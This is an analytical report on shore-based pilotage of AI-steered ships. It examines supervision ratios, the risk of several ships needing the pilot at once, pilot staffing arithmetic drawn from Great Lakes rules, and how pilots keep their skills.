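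Only one of these experiments went up to six ships. For the master's thesis *Enhancing operator situational awareness through enhanced design of Shore Control Centre interface*, Arholm (2019) divided 13 men into three groups at the Dutch maritime research institute MARIN. The men included students, working and former mariners, and two VTS operators from Rotterdam. Each man watched his ships for four half-hour sessions, three of which included an incident, such as a rudder failure or another ship breaking the collision regulations. The workstation had no audible alarms or pop-up warnings.

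| Ships watched | People | Workload score | Awareness score | Average reaction time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.80 | 1.82 | 37 seconds |
| 3 | 4 | 2.58 | 2.55 | 25 seconds |
| 6 | 5 | 2.66 | 2.61 | 52 seconds |

Participants rated their own workload and awareness, and lower scores are better in both columns. These ratings differed significantly between one ship and six, but reaction times did not. Reaction times varied widely within each group, and a lost recording left reaction times for only four people in the six-ship group.

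The passing distances were also inconclusive, with no significant difference overall between the groups. In one incident, the average distance from the other vessel was about 200 metres in the one-ship group, 56 metres in the three-ship group and 37 metres in the six-ship group. In the other two incidents, the three-ship group kept the greatest distance.

Arholm concludes that the workstation failed to support awareness of more than one ship. This fairly describes how the participants felt, but their feelings did not predict how far apart the ships passed. Watching six ships also felt hardly worse than watching three, which is odd. Perhaps the participants with three ships had already stopped following each one closely, so three more made little difference. With groups this small, the result could also be chance.

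A newer Japanese experiment came closer to real working conditions. In Murai's *Study on Competency Requirements for Remote Operators of MASS* (2026), a captain watched replays of four voyages at once, with charts, instrument readings and sound from the bridge. The captain wore an eye tracker and a heart monitor. Where he looked depended on how congested the water was, but his mental workload stayed stable across six scenarios.

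Every scenario in Murai's experiment had four ships, so it compared traffic situations rather than numbers of ships. Its result therefore does not contradict the finding that three ships are harder to watch than one. Murai does not state how many captains took part, and because the scenarios were replays, nobody had to steer a ship out of trouble. He concludes that anyone doing this work needs experience of the ship and the sea area, which is an argument for using pilots.

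None of these experiments appears to have tested licensed pilots supervising AI in compulsory pilotage waters. Pilots might do better than the participants because they know the water, or worse because a river leaves less time to react. In December 2025 Christensen and colleagues knew of no published demonstration of one operator reliably supervising several ships in realistic conditions.

### The origin of the six-ship figure

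The often-mentioned figure of six ships per operator comes from MUNIN, a European research project on unmanned ships that finished in the mid-2010s. According to Arholm, the MUNIN researchers suggested that an operator spend five minutes actively checking each ship and then half an hour passively monitoring all six. They did not explain how they had arrived at the figure of six or tested it, and they marked the results as inconclusive.

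The idea was also meant for the open sea rather than harbours. Zhang and colleagues describe one operator supervising up to six ships in the open sea with little traffic, and inspecting each ship once an hour. Porathe likewise expects one operator to oversee several ships on long ocean transits. A ship at 12 knots covers 12 nautical miles between hourly inspections. That may be harmless on the ocean, but a harbour transit could be over before the operator checked the ship again.

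Zhang and colleagues add that current displays make it hard to monitor even one uncrewed ship effectively. So the six-ship figure is a planning assumption for the ocean, and using it as a starting point for a river would be a mistake.

### Three ships in Norway

Most remote operations centres still have one operator for each ship, according to Christensen and colleagues. The best-known attempt to give each operator more ships is by Massterly, a Norwegian company that runs automated ships from shore. According to WorkBoat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone*, the company received approval in July 2025 to operate one ship from shore and was allowed two ships per operator from October. In February 2026 it finished internal testing and began a trial with three.

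The ships are the electric container ship Yara Birkeland and two electric vessels, Marit and Therese, which carry goods across the Oslofjord for the grocery company ASKO. The project, called "Chief-to-Shore", moved the chief engineer's job ashore, so it does not prove that one person can navigate three ships.

Kongsberg Maritime (2024) announced that the chief engineer would monitor and control the power system, ballast water and deck machinery of all three ships from a desk. A technician, Kenneth Vestly, worked the first three-ship shift and coordinated with bridge teams on board. Massterly's job advertisement, *AUTONOMOUS SHIPPING*, also lists the technician's post under engineering.

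The boundary may not stay this clear. The same advertisement says that technicians will eventually "monitor and control the operation of the vessel remotely", and Kongsberg says that staff at the centre can take over a ship if necessary. It also says that the crew of the Yara Birkeland fell from five to three, and would fall to two when the technician moved ashore. Krogness reported in *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner* that the Marit still had two people on board in July 2026, pending final approval. No results from the three-ship trial seem to be public.

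Three ships per engineer had also been proposed before. DNV GL (2019), now DNV, described a test on a Norwegian ferry route in which one chief engineer would operate the machinery of three vessels from an engine control centre in Molde. An engineer can cover several ships more easily than a pilot can, because chief engineers already do much of their work by watching instruments, and a slowly overheating battery usually leaves more time to respond than a ship drifting towards a bank. The Massterly trial is therefore good evidence that an engineer can cover several simple electric ships with crews on board, but very weak evidence about how many ships a pilot can cover.

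Massterly's partners want one bridge crew to oversee several ships. Krogness describes screens that normally show only the most critical information about each ship. If a ship has a problem, the system alerts the crew and rearranges the screens to give them a full view of it. If several ships have problems at once, another crew ashore takes over. That plan works only if the other crew is free, which is least likely when many ships have problems at the same time.

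*Scaling the Uncrewed Fleet* (Gilissen, 2026) reports that operators of small uncrewed survey craft are also beginning to oversee several vessels each instead of one. These craft have no one on board and much less momentum than a loaded tanker, so their operators can accept risks that a pilot cannot. Inland shipping would be the closest comparison with river pilotage, but no supervision ratio for it seems to be public.

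### Four ships in Japan

Japan has gone further in sharing the supervision of navigation itself. The Nippon Foundation (2026), which funds the national programme MEGURI2040, reports that four ships with autonomous navigation now sail on commercial routes: a passenger ferry, two container ships and a cargo ship for vehicles, 65 to 174 metres long. Two shore centres, one in a trailer that can be moved away from a disaster, can support several of the ships at once.

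The figure of four ships is for a whole centre, not for one person. In the layout that The Nippon Foundation (2024) published for the permanent centre, operators in one booth monitor several ships. If a ship needs help, a navigation officer and an engineer, each in a separate booth, support that ship alone.

The ships also keep crew on board. Satoru Kuwahara, who directs the consortium, says in NYK's *MEGURI2040 Fully Autonomous Ship Program Solving Social Issues by Developing World-leading Technologies* (2026) that the bridge can be empty when conditions permit, but the crew can step in when traffic is heavy or the system becomes unstable. He expects the system to replace one of the two people on each watch of a typical coastal cargo ship. He also suggests moving the chief engineer's job ashore, the job Massterly also chose to move.

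The most useful part of the Japanese work for a command centre is a draft rule that makes a ship's operating limits stricter as one team watches more ships. Kondo (2026) proposes it in another part of the *Study on Competency Requirements for Remote Operators of MASS*. One of his example ships may normally sail anywhere outside Tokyo Bay and the Seto Inland Sea, with up to three other vessels nearby. When the team is watching three or four ships, that ship must be in the open sea with no other vessel within a certain distance. Kondo has not yet specified the distances.

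A "team" here means two people if the ship's bridge is empty. One monitors and assists, while a more senior colleague decides on evasive manoeuvres. Four ships per team is therefore two per person, although both people are responsible for all four.

Under the scheme, if one of the four ships gets into difficulty, the team keeps that ship and immediately hands the other three to different operators. This seems better than handing over the ship in trouble, because the team already knows that ship and the situation on the others is calmer and easier to explain. Kondo's list of skills for the more junior operator includes setting priorities between ships and handing over properly when several of them exceed their limits.

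For most of the example ships, these limits would rule out supervising three or four at once in waters like those of a pilotage area. A river has banks on both sides and other ships within a mile or two, and many harbours are even busier. The draft is only a proposal, but the people who have come closest to supervising several large ships at once seem to see this as a task for open water.

### Comparisons with airports and driverless cars

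Some air traffic controllers also work from remote towers, using cameras and other sensors to manage a small airport, and sometimes more than one, from a distance. Their job is more like a VTS operator's than a pilot's, since the aircraft have their own pilots. Controllers can spread out their work by making an aircraft wait on the ground until they have time for it. A shore pilot can similarly delay a ship before its transit begins but has fewer options once it is in the channel.

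Driverless cars are closer to delegated steering, because software does the driving and calls a person when it is stuck. Simultaneous calls are a known difficulty there too. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a study of remote control at road works, quotes researchers who asked how many extra operators a centre needs when one vehicle requires a takeover. If one person had been watching N vehicles, the centre could need up to N − 1 extra operators, one for each of the other vehicles. The researchers also wanted to account for the burden of switching between vehicles.

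A shore pilot could not watch as many ships as a remote assistant can watch cars. A self-driving car that needs help can usually stop within seconds and wait, so the assistant can take calls in turn. A loaded ship may need a kilometre or more to stop, and wind and current keep moving it afterwards. A shore pilot with two urgent ships may therefore lose one while helping the other.

### When two ships need the pilot at once

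A simple calculation gives an idea of how often this would happen. Suppose each ship needs the pilot's full attention for a share p of the time, and the pilot has n ships. If the ships' needs are independent of each other, the chance that none of them needs the pilot at a given moment is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that exactly one does is np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. The chance that two or more need the pilot at once is what remains:

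1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

| Share of time each ship needs the pilot | 2 ships | 3 ships | 4 ships | 6 ships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0% | 2.8% | 5.2% | 11.4% |
| 20% | 4.0% | 10.4% | 18.1% | 34.5% |
| 30% | 9.0% | 21.6% | 34.8% | 58.0% |

Reducing how often each ship needs the pilot helps a great deal. With three ships that each need the pilot 10% of the time, more than one ship needs the pilot at once much less often than with two or three ships that each need the pilot 30% of the time. Better software could therefore matter more than a better control room, provided it reduces the work needed and not just the number of requests for help.

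The share of a real transit that needs the pilot's attention depends on which parts the pilot handles personally. Suppose, with invented numbers, that during a two-hour river passage the pilot spends 10 minutes on the exchange with the master, 12 minutes in bends, 6 minutes meeting other ships and 20 minutes at the berth. That is 48 of 120 minutes, or 40%, and with three ships the pilot would face overlapping demands 35% of the time. If a boarding pilot handles the berthing and the shore pilot's part still lasts two hours, the share falls to 23% and the overlap to about 14%.

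Even the small percentages in the table are some cause for concern. An overlap of 2.8% amounts to 13 minutes in an eight-hour watch. If each call for attention lasts three minutes, that is about nine overlaps of roughly a minute and a half each. A ship at 12 knots travels about 560 metres during each one.

A master who calls the pilot is more likely to find the pilot busy than the centre's figure for overlapping demands suggests. If three ships each need attention 10% of the time, two or more need it at once only 2.8% of the time. But when one master calls, the chance that at least one of the other two ships is already occupying the pilot is 1 − 0.9², or 19%. With six ships, the chance that the pilot is already busy rises to 41%.

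The formula is also optimistic because it assumes that the pilot can switch between ships instantly. If the pilot needs 30 seconds to reorient each time, a three-minute call takes three and a half minutes, and the overlap for three ships rises from 2.8% to 3.8%. Calls that have to wait will also tend to take longer, since a small drift becomes a bigger one. The NTNU result that people perform worse with three ships suggests that these effects are real, although it is hard to incorporate into the formula.

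### Fog, failed links and shared software

The weakest assumption is that ships need the pilot independently of one another. Fog blocks the cameras of every ship in the same reach and may put them all outside the AI's operating limits within a few minutes. A failed data link at the centre affects every ship that uses it. If the software mishandles a particular current, it will probably do so on every ship that meets it, and an update could introduce that fault on all of them overnight.

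Even rare events of this kind make overlapping demands more likely. Suppose three ships each need the pilot's attention 10% of the time in normal conditions, but 2% of the time an event makes all three need it at once. The chance that two or more ships need the pilot at the same time rises from 2.8% to 4.7%, and the chance that all three do rises from 0.1% to about 2.1%. With six ships, the chance that all six need the pilot at once rises from one in a million to about one in 50.

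A backup crew is of little use in these cases if its own ships are in the same fog. The plan Krogness describes, in which another crew takes over, and Kondo's immediate handover both assume that the trouble is confined to one team's ships. For a shared failure, the centre needs people who are not already supervising ships, or a way for most of the ships to stay safe without its help for a while. Ships with bridge teams on board would do this by stopping at the waiting places agreed before the transit.

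Ordinary traffic can also cause several ships to need a pilot's attention at once. Deep-draught ships often have to use the same high tide, so they enter the river one after another and reach the difficult bends at about the same time. Two ships also need attention at once when they meet. If the same pilot is watching both, that may be an advantage, because one person can slow one ship and tell the other what to expect without negotiating with a colleague.

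A centre can also use the timetable to keep a pilot's ships from needing close attention at the same time. If a bend takes three minutes and the ships enter the river 20 minutes apart at similar speeds, they will normally reach the bend at different times. Overlaps could then be rarer than the formula predicts. But a single delay could make two ships need attention at once, so the software should warn the watch supervisor when that is about to happen.

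The supervisor should also reduce the number of ships per pilot before conditions deteriorate. If a pilot has three ships and the forecast shows fog, two of them need another pilot or a safe place to stop. If briefing a colleague takes two minutes per ship, handing over both takes four minutes, and a ship at 12 knots travels nearly 1.5 kilometres in that time. If the supervisor waited for the fog to arrive, the pilot would have to brief colleagues on two ships while trying to guide the third.

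## Working out how many pilots are needed

A port cannot work out how many pilots to employ from the supervision ratio alone, because it also needs pilots on duty at night, at weekends and while others rest. If few ships use the centre, the port could even need more pilots than it has now.

### How the Great Lakes count their pilots

No official method for staffing a shore pilotage centre seems to exist, but the U.S. Coast Guard publishes a detailed method for pilots who board ships on the Great Lakes. Under eCFR's *Great Lakes Pilotage Regulations*, the Director of Great Lakes Pilotage divides the number of assignments at peak times in each area by the number that one pilot can complete. The time for each assignment includes travel, delays and rest as well as the hours on the ship.

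The U.S. Coast Guard's *Great Lakes Pilotage Rates* (2016) sets out the arithmetic. These are the average times for an assignment on the American part of the St. Lawrence River:

| Part of the assignment | Hours |
|---|---|
| Piloting the ship | 7.7 |
| Travel on land | 2.9 |
| Pilot boat | 0.3 |
| Delays | 0.7 |
| Administration | 0.5 |
| Mandatory rest | 10.0 |
| Total | 22.1 |

The pilot spends only about a third of this time guiding a ship. Because the whole cycle takes a little under a day, the Coast Guard assumed one pilot could move one ship a day. The late-season peak averaged five ships a day, which would take five pilots. The Coast Guard doubled this to ten because the river's pilots must be able to assign two pilots to each ship at that time of year.

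On the larger western lakes an assignment takes 36 to 39 hours, so the Coast Guard allowed seven pilots for five ships. Its total for all seven areas was 54 pilots, compared with only 36 authorised the year before. The rounding was rough, but the errors nearly cancel out, since dividing the same figures exactly gives 53.4.

Because the method sets the number of pilots by peak traffic, each pilot can take ten days off a month between the busy periods, from mid-April to mid-November. This leaves each pilot roughly 200 working days in a season of about 270 days. A port that hired only enough pilots for its average traffic would have to cancel some of those days off or make ships wait.

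Before 2016 the Coast Guard counted only the hours pilots spent on the bridge and relied on the industry's traffic forecasts. The forecasts were often too high, and pilots ended up overworked and short of revenue. The Coast Guard now uses ten years of records. A shore centre could repeat both mistakes by counting only the time a ship is on the screen and trusting a supplier's forecast of how many ships will qualify.

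The latest rule, the U.S. Coast Guard's *Great Lakes Pilotage Rates* (2026), gives a range of pilot numbers for each of the three districts. The minimums total 56 pilots and the maximums 65, and the 2026 rates pay for 57. The western district has 20 pilots, two fewer than its minimum. The proposal for that rule, the Coast Guard's *Great Lakes Pilotage Rates* (2025), takes each district's minimum from the staffing model and adds three to get the maximum. The Coast Guard's *Final Rule 2025 GL Pilotage Rates* (2024) explains that the extra three allow for industry demand and keep shipping reliable. The official range therefore spans nine pilots, or 16% of the minimum, even though the job is familiar and there are ten years of data.

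Based on the 2016 figures, a shore centre could shorten the St. Lawrence cycle by 14%, from 22.1 hours to 18.9, by eliminating the travel and the pilot boat. Most of the cycle would remain because shore pilots also need rest. Using one pilot per ship instead of two would save more, since the second pilots account for 15 of the 54 pilots.

### An invented port

As an example with invented figures, suppose a port has 40 transits a day, each lasting four hours. A pilot who boards the ship spends eight hours on each transit, including travel and preparation, and works 1,600 hours a year. The port needs 40 × 365 × 8 ÷ 1,600 = 73 pilots.

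Now suppose the port moves some transits to a shore centre and staffs the centre's seats round the clock. A year has 8,760 hours, so each seat requires 8,760 ÷ 1,600 = 5.475 pilots. The number of seats depends on how many ships are under way at once. If 10% of transits, or four a day, move ashore, the average number under way is 4 × 4 ÷ 24 = 0.67.

Ships do not arrive evenly, so the centre has to plan for more than the average. If transits start at random, the number of ships under way follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of exactly k ships is e⁻ᵐmᵏ/k!, where m is the average number under way. With an average of 0.67, there are more than two ships 3.0% of the time and more than three 0.5% of the time. To have enough capacity 99% of the time, the centre therefore has to be able to handle three ships at once.

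If 50% of transits move, the average rises to 3.33. There are then more than seven ships 2.1% of the time and more than eight 0.7% of the time, so the centre has to handle eight. The rest is addition:

| Transits moved ashore | Staffing of the centre | Seats | Shore pilots | Boarding pilots | Total, rounded up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No centre | 0 | 0 | 73.0 | 73 |
| 10% | One pilot per ship | 3 | 16.4 | 65.7 | 83 |
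| 10% | One pilot per three ships | 1 | 5.5 | 65.7 | 72 |
| 10% | One per three ships, but always two people present | 2 | 11.0 | 65.7 | 77 |
| 50% | One pilot per ship | 8 | 43.8 | 36.5 | 81 |
| 50% | One pilot per three ships | 3 | 16.4 | 36.5 | 53 |
| 50% | One per three ships, plus a reserve seat | 4 | 21.9 | 36.5 | 59 |

If 10% of transits are piloted from shore, with one pilot per ship, the port needs ten more pilots than before. Each of the shore centre's three seats is in use only 22% of the time, but the port has to staff them all day and night. If one pilot can watch three ships, the port needs only one seat, and one fewer pilot than it did before shore pilotage. That saving disappears if a second person must always be present.

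When half the transits are handled from shore, the number of ships each pilot supervises matters much more. At one ship per pilot, the port still needs eight more pilots than before, but at three ships per pilot it needs 20 fewer.

### Idle seats

This comparison favours boarding pilots over the shore centre. It counts boarding pilots only for the hours they work, but counts shore pilots for all their hours on duty, including those when there is no ship. A fairer comparison would treat idle time the same way for both groups.

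One way is to call in shore pilots only when a ship is due, as ports often do with boarding pilots. Suppose a shore transit then takes five hours of a pilot's time, four for the passage and one for preparation and the exchange with the master. Another way is to keep boarding pilots on duty round the clock too. An average of 13.3 of them would be busy at once, and the port would need 23 on duty to have enough 99% of the time. With one pilot per ship, the totals are:

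| How pilots wait for work | No centre | 10% ashore | 50% ashore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boarding pilots on call, shore seats always staffed | 73 | 83 | 81 |
| Everyone on call | 73 | 71 | 60 |
| Everyone on duty round the clock | 126 | 132 | 115 |

If everyone is on call, moving half the transits ashore saves 13 pilots, even though each pilot still guides only one ship at a time. The saving comes entirely from the hours pilots no longer spend travelling, so none of it depends on AI. Anyone who credits such a saving to the AI would overestimate what the AI can do.

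Pilots can be called in for planned transits, because the port usually knows hours ahead that a ship is coming. In a takeover, a pilot who lives 40 minutes away would arrive too late to help a ship that is drifting towards the bank. A sensible compromise would be to call pilots in for each transit and keep one spare pilot at the centre at all times. This would take 65 pilots if half the transits were piloted from shore, with one pilot per ship.

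The calculation also leaves out the burden of being on call. A pilot who may have to leave for work within the hour cannot plan the day or sleep properly. The Great Lakes method counts ten hours' rest after every assignment, and a national pilots' association told the Coast Guard that even this was too short when pilots had to travel home first. Shore pilots who live near their centre would keep more of their rest, provided the centre did not keep calling them.

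### Breaks and timetables

A pilot cannot watch screens attentively for a whole shift. If breaks and handovers take up 20% of the shift, each pilot has 1,280 hours a year at the desk, and a seat staffed round the clock needs 6.8 pilots instead of 5.5.

A timetable has the opposite effect. Four transits of four hours each fill only 16 hours of the day, so a single seat could handle them all if they never overlapped. With 20 perfectly spaced transits, there would never be more than four ships at once.

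| Staffing rule, with seats always staffed | 10% ashore, one per ship | 10% ashore, one per three | 50% ashore, one per ship | 50% ashore, one per three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 83 | 72 | 81 | 53 |
| Breaks take 20% of each shift | 87 | 73 | 92 | 58 |
| Perfect timetable | 72 | 72 | 59 | 48 |

The figures for breaks are probably too high for the centre with one pilot per ship. It has eight seats and an average of 3.33 ships, so more than half the seats usually have no ship to handle, and pilots can rest without anyone replacing them. In a centre with one seat, the only pilot cannot leave the desk while a ship is under way, which is a strong argument for always having two people there.

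At 10% ashore, a perfect timetable saves as many pilots as letting each pilot watch three ships. It is also much easier to test, because it needs no new software and no pilot has to divide their attention. Shipowners would pay for the delays when ships had to wait for their slots. A port could compare the cost of those delays with the cost of the extra seats before considering a higher supervision ratio.

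Tides can make a good timetable impossible. If the 20 transits had to start on two high tides, ten at a time, a centre would need ten seats with one ship per pilot, or four with three ships per pilot. The port would need 92 or 59 pilots respectively to staff those seats all day. It could manage with many fewer by opening most seats only around high tide, so that pilots weren't idle between tides.

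### Which assumptions matter most

The share of eligible transits and the supervision ratio work together. This table keeps the original assumptions, with shore seats always staffed and no reserve:

| Transits ashore | One ship per pilot | Two ships per pilot | Three ships per pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 83 | 77 | 72 |
| 25% | 83 | 72 | 66 |
| 50% | 81 | 59 | 53 |

When half the transits are piloted from ashore, going from one ship per pilot to two saves 22 pilots, because it halves the number of seats. Going from two to three saves only six more. This helps a cautious port, because the first step brings most of the saving and, judging by the simulator experiments, extra ships make the pilot's work harder. When only 10% of transits are piloted from ashore, going to two ships per pilot doesn't reduce the number of pilots needed.

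Minimum staffing matters most in a small centre. The rule that two people must be present adds five pilots to a centre with one seat but none to a centre with three. The second person need not be a pilot if the job is to raise the alarm or fix the equipment, but only another pilot can take over a ship. Replacing support staff with pilots is risky. In 2023 the pilots' association for the western Great Lakes tried to have its pilots track ships themselves instead of using dispatchers. According to the U.S. Coast Guard, the Director judged this unsafe and ordered the association to reinstate the dispatchers.

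Keeping pilots in reserve for simultaneous takeovers can cancel the whole saving. One reserve seat takes 5.5 pilots to staff and is enough if two ships occasionally need help at once. But if fog puts every ship outside the software's operating limits and each immediately needs its own pilot, the centre must have eight pilots on duty, and the port again needs 81 pilots. The saving of 20 pilots therefore depends on most ships being able to stop safely, or on the supervisor calling in more pilots before the fog arrives.

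The port also has to keep boarding pilots for difficult ships. A centre would start with the easiest ships in the easiest conditions, so the transits left to boarding pilots may take longer than eight hours each. If those 20 transits take nine hours each, the port needs 58 pilots rather than 53. Keeping a boarding pilot on standby round the clock, in case a link or a ship's steering fails, would add another five or six pilots.

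Berthing with tugs, which nobody has yet shown to be safe from shore, could affect the number of pilots more than any of this. If a boarding pilot has to join each of the 20 ships for the last stretch, and this takes four hours including travel, it adds 18 pilots. The total rises from 53 to 72, one fewer than without a centre. The shore pilot would spend a little less time on each ship, but if that time were three and a half hours, the centre would still need three seats.

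In 2016 the U.S. Coast Guard put off a plan to divide a long Great Lakes pilotage assignment on the St. Lawrence between two pilots, partly because the split would create more assignments than the available pilots could handle. Each change of pilot adds travel, waiting and an exchange of information. A centre that splits every transit between shore and ship would have the same problem.

### The Danish estimate of 10%

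Maritime Magazine reports in *Denmark first to launch data-driven remote pilotage* that the companies running the Danish trial expect their service to be relevant for up to 10% of DanPilot's pilotages in Danish waters.

Remote pilotage could be worthwhile on this scale even if it did not reduce the number of pilots needed. Ships would save fuel because they would not have to slow down or change course to pick up a pilot, and the pilot boat could stay in harbour. Pilots would also avoid some of their most dangerous climbs. Pilots would still board nine ships out of ten, so the remote service would not depend on solving the hardest problems, such as berthing or dense traffic.

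The estimate concerns the share of transits that are eligible. In the invented port, if that share is 10%, the number of pilots needed stays about the same or rises, depending mainly on whether shore pilots are on call. However, eligible transits may account for more than 10% of the work, because passages through open water can be long. If they took twice as much pilot time as the others, they would account for 18% of the hours.

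DanPilot sells pilotage and Danelec sells the technology, so both would profit from a larger market. That makes the low figure more believable than a high one would be. But a low figure also helps reassure pilots and regulators, and the companies have not published the calculation behind it.

### One pilot on board instead of two

Hamburg has had shore-based pilots since 1965. Stemmler (2025), in *The Future of Harbour and Sea Pilots*, explains that they use radar to advise ships from land. They mostly advise very large or deep-draught ships, which must use the service, but in fog they advise almost all ships. The advice is free and other ships may ask for it, but few do, partly because hardly anyone knows about it. Stemmler has been a harbour pilot in Hamburg for 24 years and trains other pilots on simulators.

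He suggests that some ships that now need two pilots could manage with one if a pilot ashore did more of the work. The pilots and bridge crew would need a direct audio link to the shore, and the shore station would have to take over coordinating traffic and handling radio reports. This is perhaps the most practical proposal for reducing pilot numbers, because someone with local knowledge would still be on the bridge if the link failed, and the tasks moved ashore are easy to do from there.

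Suppose four of the invented port's 40 daily transits need two pilots. The second pilots add 7.3 to the total, bringing it to 81. Replacing them with a new shore seat staffed round the clock would save only two pilots, because the seat itself would need 5.5, even if one person could support all four transits. If the port already had a radar desk with time to spare, the same change would save eight. Hamburg's existing service gives it an advantage over a port starting from nothing.

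Stemmler therefore disputes the number of pilots per boarded transit, which the original example sets at one. He has a professional interest in keeping pilots on ships, but he also expects a shortage of qualified people and thinks many pilots might welcome fewer double assignments. This is one pilot's opinion, and he makes it conditional on no loss of safety. Using fewer second pilots would make a large difference on the Great Lakes, where they account for more than a quarter of the 2016 total, but they are assigned there for the beginning and end of the season, when bad weather is common.

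### One pilot for several ships

Companies that build or run automated ships, such as Massterly's partners in Norway, hope that one person ashore will eventually navigate several of them. Nobody seems to have made a detailed case for this in pilotage, but a good one would start with long, straight reaches, most of which don't need a pilot's judgement. Software can hold a ship in the channel and monitor its speed without the lapses that boredom causes in people. If each ship needs the pilot only 10% of the time, a pilot with three ships would be needed by two or more at once less than 3% of the time, and a reserve pilot could deal with most of those cases.

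People who hold this view dispute the supervision ratio and usually assume a small reserve too. If they are right, and half the transits are eligible, the invented port could manage with 53 to 59 pilots, not counting any added for berthing. The evidence that one pilot can supervise three ships in a river is still very weak.

The number of pilots required affects large financial interests. The U.S. Coast Guard set the target pay for a Great Lakes pilot at $481,642 for 2026. At that rate, one seat staffed round the clock costs about $2.6 million a year, excluding equipment. Technology companies could charge a lot for software that removed a few seats, and shipowners would benefit if the savings lowered their fees.

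### Fewer ships that need a pilot

Some who pay for pilotage go further and question whether every transit needs a pilot. One port told the U.S. Coast Guard that it could reduce costs by ending compulsory pilotage on large open parts of the lakes, or wherever better navigation tools made up for not having a pilot. A commenter on the 2026 rates asked for a review of pilotage in the open waters, where a pilot must be on board but directs the ship only at the master's discretion. The Coast Guard replied both times that the law sets the requirement and that it has no power to change it.

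In the example, the dispute is over how many of the 40 daily transits need a pilot. If 10% of them no longer did, the port would need 66 pilots, fewer than under any of the arrangements for piloting the same ships from shore. The argument for going without a pilot is strongest where the water is wide and the crew know it well. Remote pilotage is also easiest there, so a port could build a centre for ships that later turn out not to need a pilot.

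Shippers pay $382 to $978 for each hour of pilotage on the lakes, so they have a reason to want less of it. But they don't bear all the harm from a mistake, since an oil spill also affects the people who live along the shore.

### Pilots who want to stay on the bridge

Many pilots believe that nobody ashore can fully replace them. A shore pilot misses much of what a pilot on the bridge sees, hears and feels. Stemmler adds that the pilot sometimes has to calm the crew, and it is hard to see how someone ashore could do this if the radio has just failed.

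Almost every plan for a shore centre also keeps pilots available to board ships in an emergency, which supports their argument. A pilot already on the bridge can act at once, while one who has to come by boat may arrive after the accident. Even so, IMPA has not ruled out remote pilotage and is still looking for equipment good enough to test.

Pilots who hold this view dispute the share of eligible transits and expect a port to need more boarding pilots in reserve. They have jobs and high incomes to protect, but they also know the work better than anyone else in the debate.

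Their estimate of the share of transits that are eligible could be enough to rule out a reduction in pilots, even without the other objections. If only 5% of the invented port's transits were suitable, one pilot watching up to three ships at once could cover them all. But with that post staffed round the clock, the port would need 75 pilots, two more than it has now.

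## Keeping pilots skilled when software does the routine work

The staffing calculations assume that any pilot on duty can take over a ship in trouble. Pilots learn and maintain this skill largely through ordinary transits, which software would take over first. According to Clear Seas, the standards for becoming a pilot rest on long local experience because early navigation systems had faults that people could find only "by eye", and because pilots had to be able to carry on when the technology failed.

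In the invented port, a pilot who works 1,600 hours a year and spends eight on each transit boards 200 ships. Suppose one transit in 100 brings a serious problem, such as a steering failure. That pilot would deal with two a year, while a pilot who boards only 40 ships would deal with one every two and a half years. Uneventful transits matter too, because they teach the pilot how ships normally behave in that water and so how to recognise when one is behaving oddly.

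### Losing a skill and never gaining it

An experienced pilot who moves ashore brings the experience of thousands of transits, but that skill may fade without the pilot noticing. Porathe, writing about unmanned ships, expects operators who seldom intervene to lose their "ship sense" and doubts that they could still steer a ship entirely by hand. A shore pilot, however, leaves the steering to the bridge team and mainly needs to keep the ability to judge when to turn and how fast to go.

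Newcomers have no such experience to rely on. In *Remote Pilotage*, Bouyssou Chen (2026) describes the usual route into the job: four or five years at sea as an officer, an apprenticeship, and then a licence limited to ships below a certain length. The NOBRA Board of Examiners' *Quarterly Meeting* (2026) discussed when to relax the ship size limits for its newest pilots on the lower Mississippi. These limits were apparently 656 feet (200 metres) in length and 39 feet in draught.

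A shore centre would want the smaller ships that new pilots start on, as Rotterdam's shore-based service does, because they are easier to handle. If the centre takes them all, new pilots have to start on large ships or by watching software. A new pilot who boards 40 ships a year will have done 200 transits after five years instead of 1,000, and will have met two serious problems instead of ten.

There are also fewer people to train. Schuler (2026) reports in *IMO Sounds Alarm Over Shortage of Training Berths for Future Seafarers* that many cadets in developing countries finish their studies and then wait years for a training place on a ship. IMO's programme to help them placed 19 cadets in its first phase and aims to place at least 30 in its second, which are very small numbers for a worldwide industry.

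No study seems to have measured how quickly pilots lose skill after moving ashore. Bouyssou Chen asked ten marine accident investigators from eight countries one open question about remote pilotage, and interviewed two automation experts about remotely controlled mining machines. The investigators know how accidents happen, but they had few if any accidents under remote pilotage to study, and none of the interviewees was a working pilot. Bouyssou Chen makes the reasonable guess that shore pilots might miss using their know-how and find the work boring, but does not attribute this to any interviewee.

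The Finnish Maritime Pilots' Association says, in a 2021 book that Rinkinen wrote for its library, that seafarers' skills have declined as electronic aids have multiplied. If it is right, crews will be less able to cope when a shore pilot's link fails. However, the association gives no figures, and it has an interest in showing that ships need pilots. The book collects interviews, position statements and summaries of student theses, and is good evidence of what Finnish pilots and their colleagues expected before they had tried much remote pilotage.

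### What a shore pilot has to learn

Finnpilot, the Finnish state pilotage company, told Rinkinen that shore pilots would need separate training as well as the traditional knowledge of the channel. In *The harder half of remote pilotage*, Törmä (2026) goes further and recommends a distinct certificate. Törmä was a designer on a Finnish project that ran 17 simulator exercises with three licensed pilots. Eight exercises covered ordinary pilotage, six covered remote pilotage and three tested cooperation with the vessel traffic service (VTS).

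One new skill is reading a ship through its instruments. In the remote exercises, instructors introduced drifting satellite positions, compass faults, sudden fog and a deliberate steering error that the pilot had to catch from shore. Half the remote runs had no video, and none showed the rudder angle. Participants called the runs without video some of the most demanding piloting they had done. Novia University of Applied Sciences' *Remote Pilotage Places Higher Demands on the Pilot* (2026) reports that the pilots still coped with very difficult situations, but made more cautious decisions than on a bridge.

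Novia concludes that remote pilotage takes more mental effort than ordinary pilotage. That is plausible, but the researchers deliberately made the remote runs harder than the ordinary ones by adding faults and fog, which must have caused some of the extra effort.

Shore pilots also have to direct a crew they don't know by voice. On many ships today the master leaves the steering to the pilot. In one survey that Rinkinen summarises, the pilot had handled the ship in 46 of 168 responses. A pilot ashore has to direct someone else to steer, perhaps someone less skilled. In the Finnish exercises, the master and the other officer sometimes lowered their voices and switched from English to Finnish to settle something between themselves before telling the pilot. Shore pilots need to notice this, ask what was said, and insist that the crew repeat back every important order.

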